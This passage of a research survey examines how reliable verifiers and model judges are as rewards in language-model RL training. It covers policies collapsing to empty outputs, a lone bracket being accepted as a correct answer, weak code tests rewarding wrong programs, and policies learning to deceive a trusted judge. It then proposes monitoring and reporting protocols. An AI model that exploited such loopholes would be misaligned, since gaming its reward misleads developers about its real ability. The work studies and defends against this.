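Testing the judges on worthless answers would have given a warning, but it would not have shown which run would fail. All three judges accepted some worthless answers, and the fine-tuned one accepted less gibberish than the original. Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 training runs against a model judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to return empty outputs. The runs differed in their random seeds, so testing the judge beforehand could not have predicted which five would collapse.

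### How much accuracy helps

The clearest evidence linking test scores to training results comes from the *VerifyBench* experiments by Yan and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training with judges that had 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while training with judges that had 92% or more improved it.

That isn't a general pass mark, because the experiments covered only four judges, none with an accuracy between 81% and 92%, and accuracy depends on the test set. An accuracy of 81% on the standard set means a Youden's J of 0.62, and in theory, random errors at that level should only slow learning, which doesn't fit the result. The weaker judges probably made systematic errors that the policy could exploit.

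Extra accuracy seems to help much less at the upper end. On the test set that Chen and colleagues built, their smallest verifier, xVerify-0.5B-I, was 96.9% accurate and math-verify was 65.9% accurate. But Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the reward beat training with math-verify by only 0.8 points.

Several things could explain this. Most of the 31-point gap comes from multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions, which math-verify wasn't built for. On mathematics the gap was 8 points (94.6% against 86.7%). Artificial rewrites also increased the test set from 5,194 items to 6,122, so it may contain more unusual formats than a policy would write. Finally, Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to box their answers to satisfy math-verify, which would remove some of its false negatives during training.

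Larger differences between verifiers can still matter. In the code experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. But Gupta and Joshi also cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used for training.

### Weak and strengthened tests

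The most careful comparison with natural errors concerns code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In half the runs, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about 3 per task. In the other half, it had to pass the extra tests from a later project, MBPP+, which has about 105 per task. Both halves used the same model, tasks, random seeds and amount of training. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, 1.5 points.

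The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 tasks held out from training, the models trained with the strengthened tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

This is good evidence that the weak tests did little harm in these runs, but both groups improved by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the total gain. Based on the published counts, each step appears to have used only 16 outputs, in two groups of eight. The policy would therefore have seen each task only about three times in 400 steps, which gave it few chances to learn a task's loopholes.

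The extra tests weren't perfect either. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests rejected and programs that failed on inputs the task didn't allow. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the review found more such cases. The experiment therefore compared a reward that accepts too many programs with one that sometimes rejects correct ones.

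Before training, Zhang had also run a low-compute audit to predict where the weak tests would reward wrong code. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task. A task's audit score was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, out of those that passed the original ones. If 10 programs passed the original tests and 4 of those failed the extra tests, the score was 0.4.

These scores predicted well the pattern of rewards in training. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, and the table shows the results for all three. An "apparent false positive" is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

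| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit score and apparent false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of apparent false positives on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Apparent false positives confirmed wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

For the Qwen model, apparent false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, and 2.1% on the other 173. They were concentrated in a few tasks, so repairing the tests for the worst 18 would remove about half.

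The audit predicted where wrong code would be rewarded, but not how much this would harm the policy. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the Qwen models trained with the strengthened tests were 1.6 points ahead, but the DeepSeek models were 1.4 points behind. Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

During training, the share of apparent false positives among rewarded programs stayed level for two of the models and fell slightly for the third. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without training the policy to make them more often. Zhang also ran 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no increase in that share, although a rise of four percentage points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

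One likely reason is that a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless on another task, whereas a model judge can mark a lone bracket correct on any question. A policy that discovers the bracket once can then use it on every question.

### Why test results expire

A test measures a verifier's error rates on one set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. The error rates can therefore rise or fall even if the verifier's rules stay the same.

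Mistakes may become harder to recognise as the policy improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested verifiers that judge solutions without a reference answer, using outputs from 15 models of different strength. According to Gupta and Joshi, the true-negative rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejected, fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the outputs got stronger, so the false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If the verifier accepted 90% of correct outputs throughout, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The true-negative rate also trended downward with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two other prompts.

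Part of the fall may come from problem difficulty, because strong models fail mainly on hard problems. Verifiers with a reference answer should show a smaller fall, since they can compare a convincing wrong answer with the right one. The study also compared different models, which may differ more from each other than a single policy changes during training.

Zhang found a similar pattern with wrong programs that had passed MBPP's original tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model than the Qwen policy, tried to tell these from correct programs by reading the code without running it. The area under its ROC curve was 0.894 for the small Qwen policy's programs and 0.617 for its own. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 0.786 on the Qwen policy's programs and 0.639 on its own. Each large model did about as poorly on the other's programs as on its own, which suggests that the stronger models'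 mistakes were harder to spot. However, Zhang could not rule out a bias towards a judge's own work.

A few studies have measured how the accuracy of rewards changes during training when the rewards are less reliable than a comparison with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the policy's most common answer to each question served as the reference. Over roughly 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

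Training can also change the format of answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* describes this in CRISP, a method that shortens a model's reasoning by training it to imitate the outputs it would write if told to be concise. CRISP does not use a scorer as a reward. After 100 steps, Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500 shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The model also wrote plainer mathematics and more often put its answer on the "Answer:" line that the prompt asked for.

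The next table gives the percentage of outputs accepted before and after this training. The strict scorer looks only for the "Answer:" line and compares strings.

| Model | Strict scorer | Math-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.55 → 84.97 | 96.35 → 93.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.05 → 84.17 | 94.53 → 91.00 |

For the 8B model, the strict scorer shows a gain of 66 points and math-verify shows a loss of 3. Most of that loss was also a scoring error, because math-verify missed some answers that were no longer in a box, such as words and fractions written without LaTeX. A second pass that put the text after "Answer:" in a box recovered 3.2 points for the 8B model and 5.5 for the 14B model, but added at most 0.7 points before training. With this correction, the 8B model lost less than 1 point and the 14B model improved slightly.

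If the corrected verdicts are right, the strict scorer's false-negative rate for the 8B model fell from about 81% to 12%, while math-verify's rose from less than 1% to about 3%. A developer who chose between them using the original outputs would have had accurate error rates, but only for a writing style that the model soon stopped using.

### Training with and without the reward

Because test results predict training imperfectly, developers may prefer to train with the reward and check whether the policy improves. This tests the reward's usefulness most directly, but a policy can improve even when its reward carries no information.

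Comparing a trained model only with its untrained version can be misleading, because even random rewards can raise scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored 29.1 points higher on MATH-500 than the untrained model, but only 7.7 points higher than the same model trained with random rewards.

Clipping and memorised test problems are two possible causes of the gain, and some direct evidence supports memorisation. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without memorised problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Gupta and Joshi also list a third explanation, that strong models may benefit from random rewards regardless of model family. Its supporters argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and they found gains in models other than Qwen.

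Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Someone testing a reward needs much the same controls whichever explanation is right. The comparison needs one group of runs with random rewards and another group rewarded only for format, since a model can gain many points by learning to put its answer in the right place. It should include at least two model families. It should also include some problems published after the models' training data ended, because the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

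The same scorer should also grade every model, ideally not the one that supplied the reward. Otherwise a change in format can look like a change in ability, as it did with CRISP.

Comparing training runs can also miss serious faults in a reward. MBPP's original tests rewarded many wrong programs, but the tests would have looked harmless in a comparison of held-out scores. A short run can end before a fault appears. For example, a 400-step trial of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge would have ended before the policy learned to fool it.

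Small benefits also take many training runs to detect. Even with five runs for each reward, Zhang could measure the difference in held-out accuracy only to within about 0.6 to 0.8 points either way. One run with xVerify and one with math-verify would therefore provide very little evidence about a gain of 0.8 points. Particular errors are easier to find with labelled outputs, and the training comparison can then show whether removing those errors helps.

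### What to recheck and report

The oracle check is the most useful measurement to repeat during training, but comparing only the average rewards can hide errors. If the oracle is right, the average training reward minus the average oracle reward equals the share of outputs the verifier wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. If the verifier wrongly accepts 40 of 1,000 outputs and wrongly rejects 10, the average training reward is 3 percentage points too high, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. If it wrongly rejects 40 instead, the two averages are equal even though 8% of the verdicts are wrong. The developer should therefore record both kinds of disagreement separately and read examples of each.

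Some warning signs are very easy to monitor. A sudden jump in reward is a reason to read the newly rewarded outputs before continuing. Counts of empty outputs, very short answers and missing boxes would have exposed several of the failures described above. For code, researchers can update the original audit with programs the model writes during training. In Zhang's experiment, these programs revealed weak tests on 74 tasks that the first audit had marked as clean because it sampled only 16 programs per task, too few to catch every problem.

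Policies can also fool the oracle. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that deceived the more trusted judge as well. Human review of some of the outputs that both judges accept would help detect this.

Their October 2026 survey also proposes a protocol for reporting results. The table lists the protocol's main items for rewards that use a reference answer or tests.

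| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | name, version, extraction settings, coverage and output limit; the scorer used for the final evaluation, listed separately |
| Errors | both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors depend on format or content; results on adversarial answers; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | oracle reward beside training reward; best and final checkpoints; variation between seeds; success with one attempt and with several |
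| Evaluation | more than one model family; random-reward and format-reward runs; recent benchmarks and a check for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Data | an audit of the reference answers; the verdicts and code |

Huang and colleagues' best scores don't show the collapse, which would have been visible if they had reported the final checkpoint as well as the best one. Measuring success over several attempts also matters, because a policy can become more reliable on problems it already solves while losing the ability to solve others.

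The call for more than one model family addresses a weakness in the research, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.
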